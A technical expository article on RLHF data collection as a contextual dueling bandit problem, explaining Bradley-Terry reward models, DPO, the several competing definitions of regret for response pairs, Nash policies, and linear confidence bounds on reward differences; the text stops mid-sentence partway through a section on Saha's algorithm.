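# Choosing prompts and responses for human comparison in RLHF: the regret-minimizing approach

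## How comparisons train a language model, and where choice enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. A person reads a prompt and two responses, and picks the better one. Engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to thousands of these choices so that it can score responses nobody has judged. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. The method suits work such as summarizing an article or answering a question tactfully, where people can recognize a good result more easily than define one.

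Each comparison costs money or takes up a user's attention. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) estimate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, require more than four years of full-time work. It therefore matters which comparisons people are asked to make. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers have studied how to choose them as a contextual dueling bandit, a learning problem in which each round has a prompt, and the learner shows two responses and finds out only which one the rater preferred.

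### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the modern form of the loop for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and said which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on those predictions while contractors continued to compare new clips. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, with labelers picking the best of four continuations or summaries.

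*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a common template for later work. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise choices, and the team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on all the pairs. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored higher, using 31,000 prompts without human labels. The language model is the policy in this step, meaning the rule that gives each possible response to a prompt its probability.

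### What a choice reveals about reward

Fitting a reward model takes an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

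where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards make the choice a coin toss. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way.

The reward model's parameters are the ones that make the observed choices most probable. With $y_w$ for the response that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost, training minimizes

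$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Only the difference between two rewards appears in either formula. Suppose one adds an amount $f(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$. Then

$$\big[r(x,y_1) + f(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2) + f(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

so every predicted choice stays as it was, and so does the loss. Rewards of 2 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as rewards of 102 and 101. Since $f$ can differ from prompt to prompt, comparisons within prompts also cannot show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. More data does not help with this.

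People set the reward's zero point by convention, so a learner can be more or less sure only of differences in reward. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored zero on average. The theoretical paper *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) instead requires the entries of the reward model's parameter vector to sum to zero.

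### From rewards to a policy

The policy does not simply chase the highest score. Standard RLHF maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

with the second term also averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model that training starts from. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It preserves some variety in the output, and it keeps the policy among responses like those the reward model learned from, where its scores mean something. In their style tasks it also did part of the job outright, because raters judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent.

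This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving the first equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective shows why. For each prompt, the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

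The formula shifts the reference probabilities exponentially toward responses with higher reward. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the less likely one has a reward higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, its odds grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, which raises its probability to 45%. With $\beta = 0.1$, its probability rises to nearly 100%. Adding $f(x)$ to all the rewards multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number, so the best policy also depends only on reward differences.

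Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this solution into a shortcut. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The sum $Z(x)$ runs over all possible responses, which makes it impractical to compute, but it cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula because it is the same for both responses to a prompt. The formula then predicts the rater's choice in terms of the policy's probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this prediction to fit the language model to the choices, with the same loss as before, and skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The reward remains implicit in the ratio of the two models' probabilities.

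DPO is simpler to run, but it has not made separate reward models obsolete. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026) tried methods without a reward model, using simulated raters, and could not make them competitive with their own online method, which uses one.

### Passive and active collection

The usual way to collect comparisons is passive sampling, which draws a prompt at random from a corpus, draws two responses from the language model, and sends them to a rater. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with active exploration, in which the learner uses the results of earlier comparisons to choose the next one.

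This distinction is separate from the question of when the language model gets its updates, though people sometimes confuse the two. In offline collection, every response comes from the starting model. In online collection, the model improves as the choices arrive, so later comparisons involve better responses. The timing by itself can matter a good deal. Labelers in the study by Ziegler and colleagues preferred the policy with online data 71% of the time on one summarization task, although they saw no real difference on the style tasks. But online collection can be entirely passive. The plain online method that Asghari and colleagues use as a baseline samples sixteen responses to each prompt from the current model and requests a comparison of two chosen at random.

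Active exploration can only help if some comparisons are more informative than others. A reward model might give each response in a pair a 50% chance of winning because raters are evenly split, or because it has too little data to tell which they prefer. Suppose one pair consists of two equally pretty names for a boat. Raters split evenly over them and would still do so after a thousand comparisons. Every reward function that fits the data gives each name about a 50% chance, so another answer would not favor any of these functions over the rest. Now suppose a second pair consists of two explanations of a tax rule, a subject on which there are no comparisons yet. Half of the reward functions that fit the data give the first explanation a 95% chance of winning, and the other half give it 5%. A single answer from a rater would shift the weight on these two groups from 50/50 to 95/5.

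More comparisons would remove the doubt about the tax explanations, which is epistemic uncertainty, but not the even split over boat names, which is rater noise (aleatoric uncertainty, in the statistical literature). If a reward model outputs only one number per response, its output doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Rater noise is large in practice. The contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves on about 60% of four-way comparisons, where random guessing would give 25%. They note that similar responses are especially hard to judge consistently. Two samples from the same policy are often similar, so passive sampling probably produces a fair number of these hard comparisons. Some errors also don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the reward difference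 grows. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however obvious the choice.

Doubt has proved hard to tell from noise in practice. Gleave and Irving tested several rules for selecting 4,096 comparisons from an existing collection of judgments on summaries. Choosing the pairs with predictions nearest 50% did no better than choosing at random, and they suspect that this rule mostly found noisy pairs. They then trained a reward ensemble, a set of reward models whose disagreement is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Choosing the pairs on which the models disagreed most did not beat random choice either. The disagreement correlated only weakly with the ensemble's errors (0.36 at best), perhaps because all the models started from the same pretrained model. Gleave and Irving note that their test may understate what active exploration can do, since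 they could only select from existing pairs. Still, their results suggest that an active method needs a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty to be useful.

### The dueling bandit, round by round

The theory for choosing comparisons predates language models. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks among options and sees the payoff only of what it picked. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009), Yue, Broder and colleagues changed the feedback so that the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins a noisy comparison. They had search engines in mind. A user cannot score a page of results, but if the engine mixes the results of two ranking methods, the user's clicks show which method they prefer. Later work usually cites the journal version, *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* (2012).

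*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added a context, such as the user's query, that the learner sees before it picks. The best option may depend on this context. The paper also dropped the assumption that a single best option exists. A population's preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, even when each person's own preferences are consistent. The learner therefore aims for a randomized policy that wins at least half its duels against any other policy. Most work on RLHF avoids circular preferences by assuming the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a reward on a single scale and so rules them out.

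Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, spell out how the pieces map onto language models: the context is the prompt, the two actions are the responses, and the environment is the human rater. With the options that other work has added, round $t$ goes like this:

1. A prompt $x_t$ arrives, or the learner picks one.
2. The learner picks two responses, $y_t$ and $y_t'$.
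3. The learner asks a rater to compare them, or decides that the answer is not worth the cost.
4. If it asked, it sees one bit, which is 1 with probability $\sigma\big(r(x_t,y_t) - r(x_t,y_t')\big)$ and 0 otherwise.
5. It updates its estimate of the reward, and perhaps the language model too.

Early theory for language models used the bandit framing but didn't let the learner choose the prompt, the pair of responses or when to ask for a comparison. In January 2023, Zhu and colleagues analyzed what one can learn from a fixed set of comparisons collected by someone else. Later work gives the learner some of these choices, though seldom all three at once. Dwaracherla and colleagues draw prompts at random and let the learner pick two responses out of 100 samples from the language model. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, let the learner pick both the prompt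 and the pair during training. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, present a theoretical algorithm in which prompts arrive at random and the learner asks only when its uncertainty about the comparison exceeds a threshold. They count the questions separately from the regret, which is the shortfall in quality of the responses shown.

How much control a learner has depends on who compares the responses. A company that pays annotators can send them any prompt, and a bad response only wastes the annotator's time. A chat service has to answer the prompts its users type, and when it asks a user to choose between two responses, the user has only those two to work with.

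## What regret measures when two responses are shown

Regret measures how far the responses a learner shows fall short of the best ones it could have shown. An ordinary bandit shows one option per round, so each round has one shortfall, but a dueling bandit shows two options, and researchers combine their shortfalls in several ways. The method of combining them determines which comparisons have high regret, and therefore which ones a regret-minimizing algorithm avoids.

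Let $y^*$ be the highest-reward response to prompt $x$. The shortfall of a response $y$ is $g(y) = r(x,y^*) - r(x,y)$. This is a difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so comparisons give information about it.

### Scoring a pair by reward

Three common scores for a pair $(y, y')$ are

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(y)+g(y')\big]}_{\text{average-reward}}, \qquad \underbrace{\min\{g(y),\,g(y')\}}_{\text{better-of-two}}, \qquad \underbrace{\max\{g(y),\,g(y')\}}_{\text{worse-of-two}}.$$

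Cumulative regret is the sum over all $T$ rounds of whichever per-round score is used. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, give the average and better-of-two versions. The better response's regret is the smaller of the two, so it never exceeds their average. An upper bound on average regret therefore also holds for better-of-two regret, and they analyze only the average.

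Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of 1.0, 0.8, −1.0 and −1.2. Their shortfalls are 0, 0.2, 2.0 and 2.2. Comparing A and B gives an average-reward regret of (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1. Comparing A and D gives (0 + 2.2)/2 = 1.1, eleven times as much. But better-of-two regret is 0 for both pairs, because both include A.

Under better-of-two regret, a learner that has strong evidence that A is best can put A in every pair and use the other slot for experiments without adding regret. Under average-reward regret, every experiment adds regret, so the learner must eventually compare A with itself. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017) gives an algorithm whose better-of-two regret stays below a constant however long it runs. Its companion algorithm, for regret that counts both options, has a bound that grows with $\log T$. *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling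 Bandits* (Saad, Carpentier and colleagues, 2024) explains that no algorithm can avoid this logarithmic growth when regret counts both options.

### Scoring a pair by votes

When Yue and colleagues introduced dueling bandits, they had no reward function to work with. They measured how much more often than half the time the best option would beat each option on display. Averaged over the pair, this gives

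$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(P(y^* \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) + \big(P(y^* \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big].$$

Regret can be read as the share of users who would have preferred the best response to the one they got. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $P(y^* \succ y)$ is $\sigma(g(y))$. Response A beats B 55% of the time and D 90% of the time, so the query (A,B) scores 0.025 and (A,D) scores 0.20.

| Query | Average-reward | Better-of-two | Worse-of-two | Preference probability |
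|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (A,B) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| (A,D) | 1.1 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.200 |
| (B,C) | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.215 |
| (C,D) | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.391 |

The queries (A,D) and (B,C) tie on average reward. Better-of-two regret favors (A,D) because it contains the best response, and worse-of-two regret favors (B,C) because it avoids the worst one. Preference probability narrowly favors (A,D). The logistic curve is nearly flat for large reward differences, so replacing C with D only changes how often A wins from 88% to 90%, while replacing A with B changes it by five points.

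The flattening also limits how much a terrible response can add to regret. If D's reward fell from −1.2 to −10, the average-reward regret of (A,D) would rise from 1.1 to 5.5, but its preference-probability regret could never exceed 0.25. Liu and colleagues define regret as the sum of the two probability terms and then rewrite it as average-reward regret under the Bradley-Terry model. These two quantities are not equal and can rank queries differently, though they are zero for the same queries. For small reward differences, the sum is about half the average-reward regret (0.05 against 0.1 for (A,B)).

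Papers define "strong regret" differently, so readers should check the formula. Yue and colleagues use the sum of the two probability terms, Saad and colleagues use their average, and the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) uses the larger of the two. Under these definitions, the query (B,C) has a strong regret of 0.43, 0.22 and 0.38, respectively. "Weak regret" is defined more consistently, as the regret of the better of the two responses.

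### The policy at the end

Simple regret ignores everything the learner showed along the way and scores only the policy $\hat\pi$ that it delivers when data collection ends. One can average over prompts or take the worst one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[r(x,y^*) - r(x,\hat\pi(x))\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{x}\big[r(x,y^*) - r(x,\hat\pi(x))\big].$$

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts, each with the four responses above, and the final policy picks A for 999 of them and D for the last. The average regret is 0.0022 and the worst-case regret is 2.2.

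*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) and *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) both measure regret on the worst prompt. A small worst-case regret guarantees good responses under any mix of prompts, which is useful when users' prompts differ from those in the annotation campaign. However, a single hopeless prompt can dominate the score, and the prompts people might type probably always include one.

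### Regret with the KL penalty

None of the scores so far includes the price that standard RLHF puts on leaving the reference policy. If $J(\pi)$ is the KL-regularized objective and $\pi^*$ the policy that maximizes it, the regret of round $t$ becomes

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

The equality holds because, for each prompt, the objective equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi^*)$. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) uses this measure for learning from comparisons, and counts regret only for the policy that draws the first response of each pair.

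The benchmark is now a randomized policy, so always giving the best response incurs some regret. If the reference policy gives each of the four responses 25% and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy gives A 59%, B 39%, and C and D 2% between them. A policy that always answers A has a regularized regret of 0.27, because the penalty for moving further from the reference policy outweighs the extra reward. The optimal policy has zero regularized regret, but its average reward is 0.12 below A's.

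*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, with numerical rewards, regularized regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Such a bound and a $\sqrt{T}$ bound on plain-reward regret are for different objectives, so the slower growth doesn't mean that the first algorithm is better.

### When preferences run in a circle

All of this assumes that a best response exists. Suppose raters compare three summaries of an article, one brief, one detailed and one funny. A third of the raters rank them brief, detailed, funny. Another third rank them detailed, funny, brief, and the rest rank them funny, brief, detailed. Two thirds of the raters then prefer the brief summary to the detailed one, two thirds prefer the detailed one to the funny one, and two thirds prefer the funny one to the brief one, so no reward function fits these preferences.

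The randomized policy that Dudík and colleagues aim for instead, which at least ties with every opponent, is called a von Neumann winner. Here it picks each summary a third of the time. Against the brief summary it ties with itself, loses most duels when it draws the detailed one, and wins most when it draws the funny one:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

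Such a policy always exists. If two players each choose a response and the preferred one wins, the game is symmetric, so neither player has an advantage. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees a mixed strategy that never does worse than even. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of the game, and recent papers usually call it the Nash policy. When one response beats all the others, as A does in the earlier example, the von Neumann winner always picks it.

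An older alternative is the Borda winner, the response most likely to beat a randomly chosen one. Dudík and colleagues object that adding identical copies of a losing response can change the Borda winner. The objection seems serious for language models, whose samples contain many near-copies. It is weaker when a reward function exists, as Mehta and colleagues assume for their algorithm, which is built on a Borda score.

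With no $y^*$ to compare against, regret needs a different benchmark. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, use the strongest challenger in each round:

$$\max_{y}\;\mathbb{E}\big[P(y \succ y_t) + P(y \succ y_t') - 1\big],$$

where the expectation is over the learner's own random choice of the pair. They call this best-response regret. A learner that always shows the brief summary twice scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 per round, because the funny summary would beat it. A learner that draws both summaries at random from the von Neumann winner scores 0.

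Dudík and colleagues had used a weaker benchmark, a single policy fixed for all $T$ rounds. A learner might show two copies of the brief summary, then two of the detailed one, then two of the funny one, and repeat. Any fixed challenger wins as much as it loses over a full cycle, so regret against it is zero. But an opponent who knows which summary the learner will show next beats it every time, and best-response regret is 1/3 in every round. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that a bound on best-response regret implies one on the older measure, up to a lower-order term. Bounding best-response regret requires assuming that the learner's class of models contains the true preferences. Without that assumption, it can grow in proportion to $T$ whatever the learner does.

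Papers on Nash policies often report the duality gap instead, which is zero only at equilibrium, as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes. Half the gap is the amount by which the best opponent's win rate against the policy exceeds 50%. Many of these papers add KL penalties for both players, which moves the equilibrium, so a policy with no gap in the penalized game may still have one in the original game. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) aim to remove this bias in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*.

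### Who bears the regret

The right measure depends on who reads the bad responses. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the subjects are patients, so a poor choice harms them during the trial. A firm testing several formulas for a skin cream cares only about the one it ends up selling.

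RLHF can collect comparisons from live users or paid annotators. A bad response is a loss to a live user, which cumulative regret counts, but it only wastes a paid annotator's time. Scheid and colleagues choose simple regret because, they write, "there is no harm for anyone" when labelers rate two bad responses. This is a little too strong for annotators who have to read violent or abusive text, but reward shortfall would be a poor measure of that harm anyway. Liu and colleagues also distinguish users from annotators, and their SEA algorithm has a separate setting for each.

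Avoiding bad responses can be counterproductive in an annotation campaign. Scheid and colleagues describe two optimal responses that lie close together in the model's embedding space. Comparing them incurs almost no regret but yields very little useful feedback, while comparing one of them with a worse response elsewhere in the space is more informative.

For live users, the choice of regret measure should depend on how they use the pair. Average-reward regret fits people who read both responses. Better-of-two regret fits people who use only the response they prefer, which is the case Saad and colleagues have in mind. If a single bad response can do damage, as with medical advice, it seems right to count the worse of the two. The argument for cumulative regret is weaker when a service shows pairs on only 1% of its traffic and answers the other 99% with its current best policy, because most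 users then depend on that policy's simple regret throughout learning.

Ji and colleagues do not follow this logic. They motivate their work by the cost of human labels, yet they bound cumulative regret and count only the first response, $g(y_t)$. They reason that a user picks the preferred response and that only the selected one matters. But the user may not pick the first, and their theoretical algorithm draws the second uniformly at random from all possible responses. In the four-response example, that algorithm could show A first in every round and have zero regret by this definition, while its average-reward regret would stay at 0.55 per round. A chat service could hardly show its users random responses. An annotation campaign could, but then the regret bound has little direct meaning, and their separate bound on the number of queries is the result that matters.

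Mehta and colleagues also start from annotation costs. They call their result a "regret bound", but their theorem limits how far the final policy falls short at the worst prompt. That measure suits their purpose, and only the label is confusing. Liu and colleagues criticize Dwaracherla and colleagues for a mismatch in the algorithm itself. The algorithm comes from work on cumulative regret, but the experiments measure the quality of the resulting responses.

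### Converting cumulative regret into simple regret

A cumulative bound can still be useful when only the final policy matters. Bubeck and colleagues give the standard conversion for ordinary bandits, which is to recommend each option with probability equal to the share of rounds in which the learner chose it. The expected simple regret then equals the expected cumulative regret divided by the number of rounds.

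The same works for pairs when prompts arrive at random from the distribution that the finished model will face. For each new prompt, one picks a past round at random, takes the learner as it stood in that round, and flips a coin to decide which of its two responses to give. The expected shortfall is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{g(y_t)+g(y_t')}{2}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}{T},$$

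where $R_T$ is the cumulative average-reward regret. If $R_T$ is at most $10\sqrt{T}$, then 10,000 rounds bring simple regret down to 0.1, and halving it again takes 40,000. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) has a similar result for Nash policies, in which the average of all the learner's policies has a duality gap of at most twice the regret per round.

The conversion fails for better-of-two regret because a bound on that regret guarantees that one response in each pair is good but doesn't identify which. A learner that shows A and D in every round has zero better-of-two regret, but choosing between them by coin flip gives an average shortfall of 1.1. The conversion also gives little information about the worst prompt. With 1,000 equally common prompts, an average shortfall of 0.0022 could come from a shortfall of 2.2 on one prompt and none on the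 rest. And if the learner chose the prompts, the average is over those prompts rather than the ones users will send.

Even where the guarantee holds, it covers a mixture of every policy the learner used, including the poor early ones. Serving that mixture means storing all the old versions of the language model. Developers would rather ship the last version, which is probably better, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

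A deeper problem is that small cumulative regret limits how small simple regret can become. Bubeck and colleagues prove that if an algorithm guarantees cumulative regret of order $\varepsilon(n)$ after $n$ rounds, its simple regret on some problems is at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two best options and $D$ is a constant that depends on the problem. The best cumulative algorithms have $\varepsilon(n) = \log n$, so their simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of $n$. Trying every option equally often makes it shrink exponentially. Low cumulative regret requires the learner to drop options that look inferior after a few trials. Occasionally the best option has an unlucky start, and the learner returns to it too rarely to find out.

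This theorem concerns long runs with a short, fixed list of options and numerical payoffs. Bubeck and colleagues also found that algorithms built for cumulative regret can beat equal sampling on simple regret at small and moderate budgets. RLHF seems closer to that situation, because it has thousands of possible responses and a limited labeling budget. Still, the conflict persists in contextual bandits, where Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues (2023) prove in *Proportional Response* that no algorithm can have both the best worst-case rate for cumulative regret and a simple regret that adapts to how easy the problem is.

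The conflict is sharper when the data must give accurate estimates of all rewards or be reused for a different goal. *Learning Peer Influence Probabilities with Linear Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that in some linear problems, an algorithm with the best rate of cumulative regret, $\sqrt{T}$, has an estimation error that falls no faster than $T^{-1/4}$. Reaching the best error rate, $T^{-1/2}$, makes regret grow in proportion to $T$. Constants aside, the error after 10,000 rounds would be 0.1 at the slower rate and 0.01 at the best rate. In simulations in *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting* (2024), a standard bandit algorithm's regret per round approached zero on one task, but its data never improved the policy for a second task with a different reward. Choosing at random 10% of the time fixed this but added a constant regret per round on the first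 task.

### Regret is not the number of queries

No regret measure includes the number of labels an annotation team pays for. Comparing A with itself 1,000 times has zero regret by every definition in the table, but it uses 1,000 labels and provides no information. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use a separate term, sample complexity, for the number of comparisons a learner needs before it can identify the best option with a given confidence. Every comparison adds one to that number, however bad its responses are.

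The two measures can favor different queries. Yue and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two options is better grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the winner's margin above 50%. The margin is 0.05 for A over B and 0.40 for A over D, so separating A from B takes about 65 times as many labels. Each query comparing A with B has an eighth of the preference-probability regret of one comparing A with D, but the total regret is still eight times as large. Whether separating A from B is worth this depends on how much reward a mistake would lose, which is 0.2 for picking B and 2.2 for picking D.

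Ji and colleagues prove separate bounds on regret and the number of queries. Here $d$ is the number of features describing a response, and $\Delta$ is the smallest nonzero shortfall of any response to any prompt. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order $d^2/\Delta$, and the number of queries is at most of order $d^2/\Delta^2$. Halving $\Delta$ therefore doubles the regret bound and quadruples the query bound. If the algorithm queries in all $T$ rounds, it makes $T$ queries and the regret bound becomes $d\sqrt{T}$.

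Their regret also includes the rounds in which the learner doesn't ask for a comparison. A chat service still has to answer its users in those rounds, so the responses matter even though nobody labels them. In an annotation campaign, such a round is just a prompt that wasn't sent to annotators.

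## Uncertainty about reward differences and the responses that could still be best

To keep regret low, a learner has to work out which responses could still be best, using only the answers to earlier comparisons. The theory is most complete when the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. In that case one can derive how precisely the data determine each reward difference, identify the responses that could still be best, and prove how fast regret grows.

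### Rewards as weighted features

The linear reward assumption is

$$r(x,y) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \theta^*_i\, \phi_i(x,y),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the response and $\theta^*$ holds the weights that the learner has to find. For language models, the features usually come from a neural network. Scheid and colleagues suggest removing the last layer of a trained model and using what the layer below it outputs. Most papers also fix the scale by giving $\phi$ and $\theta^*$ a length of at most 1, so that two rewards differ by at most 2.

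A comparison of $y$ and $y'$ depends only on the feature difference $z = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')$, because the reward difference is $\theta^* \cdot z$. All prompts share the same weights $\theta^*$, so a label on two summaries also improves the estimated reward difference between two emails if the emails differ in similar features. This is why the bounds below contain $d$ and not the number of prompts.

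The assumption is strong. The features must already capture whatever raters care about, and they must stay fixed while the learner collects data, but they change when a neural reward model trains all its layers.

### How precisely the data determine a reward difference

After $t$ comparisons, the learner has feature differences $z_1, \dots, z_t$ and outcomes $o_1, \dots, o_t$, each 1 or 0. It estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, as in ordinary reward model training, and calls the result $\hat\theta$. The other object it needs is the data matrix

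$$V = \sum_{s=1}^{t} z_s z_s^\top .$$

For a direction $u$, the number $u^\top V u = \sum_s (u \cdot z_s)^2$ is large if many comparisons were between responses that differ along $u$. We write $\|u\|_V$ for its square root.

At the maximum of the likelihood the gradient is zero, so $\sum_s \big(o_s - \sigma(\hat\theta \cdot z_s)\big) z_s = 0$. Let $\varepsilon_s = o_s - \sigma(\theta^* \cdot z_s)$ be the rater noise in comparison $s$, which averages zero. Substituting gives

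$$\sum_s \big[\sigma(\hat\theta \cdot z_s) - \sigma(\theta^* \cdot z_s)\big] z_s = \sum_s \varepsilon_s z_s .$$

Now let $1/\kappa$ be the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the reward differences that can occur. Taking the dot product of both sides with $\hat\theta - \theta^*$ makes the left side at least $\frac{1}{\kappa}\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_V^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most $\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_V$ times $\|\sum_s \varepsilon_s z_s\|_{V^{-1}}$. Dividing through,

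$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_V \;\le\; \kappa\, \Big\|\sum_s \varepsilon_s z_s\Big\|_{V^{-1}} .$$

The norm on the right is the accumulated noise, scaled by how much data each direction has. A standard concentration inequality keeps it below order $\sqrt{d \log t}$ with high probability, even if the learner chose each comparison in the light of earlier answers. So $\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_V \le \beta$ for some $\beta$ of order $\kappa\sqrt{d \log t}$. One more use of Cauchy–Schwarz turns this into a confidence bound on any reward difference:

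$$\big|\hat\theta \cdot z - \theta^* \cdot z\big| \;\le\; \beta\, \|z\|_{V^{-1}} = \beta \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}.$$

Suppose there are two features, and the responses differed by 1 in only the first feature in 100 comparisons and by 1 in only the second in four comparisons. Then $V$ is diagonal, with entries 100 and 4. A new pair that differs by 1 in only the first feature has a width $\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$ of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, and one that differs by 1 in only the second has a width of $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$. These widths don't depend on which response the human prefers in the new pair, so the learner can compute them before asking.

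### Why not measure uncertainty response by response

Comparisons reveal only reward differences, so it does not work to compute an uncertainty for each response on its own, $\|\phi(x,y)\|_{V^{-1}}$, and ask about the responses with the largest values, though that would be simpler.

If the example had a third feature, equal to 1 if the prompt asks for computer code and 0 otherwise, that feature would cancel in every $z$. Its weight would therefore stay unknown, and a rule based on single responses would keep selecting code prompts forever.

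The same thing happens less starkly with similar responses. In terms of variances,

$$\mathrm{Var}[r - r'] = \mathrm{Var}[r] + \mathrm{Var}[r'] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[r, r'].$$

If the rewards of two nearly identical answers each have a standard deviation of 1.0 and their correlation is 0.99, the difference between the rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.14. If the answers were unrelated and their rewards uncorrelated, it would be 1.41, ten times as large.

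### The responses that remain in contention

The confidence bound makes it possible to drop responses that the data have ruled out. Saha, in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (2021), built an algorithm on this idea called Maximum-Informative-Pair. Each round brings a prompt with $K$ responses. A response $y$ stays in the running if, for every rival $y'$,

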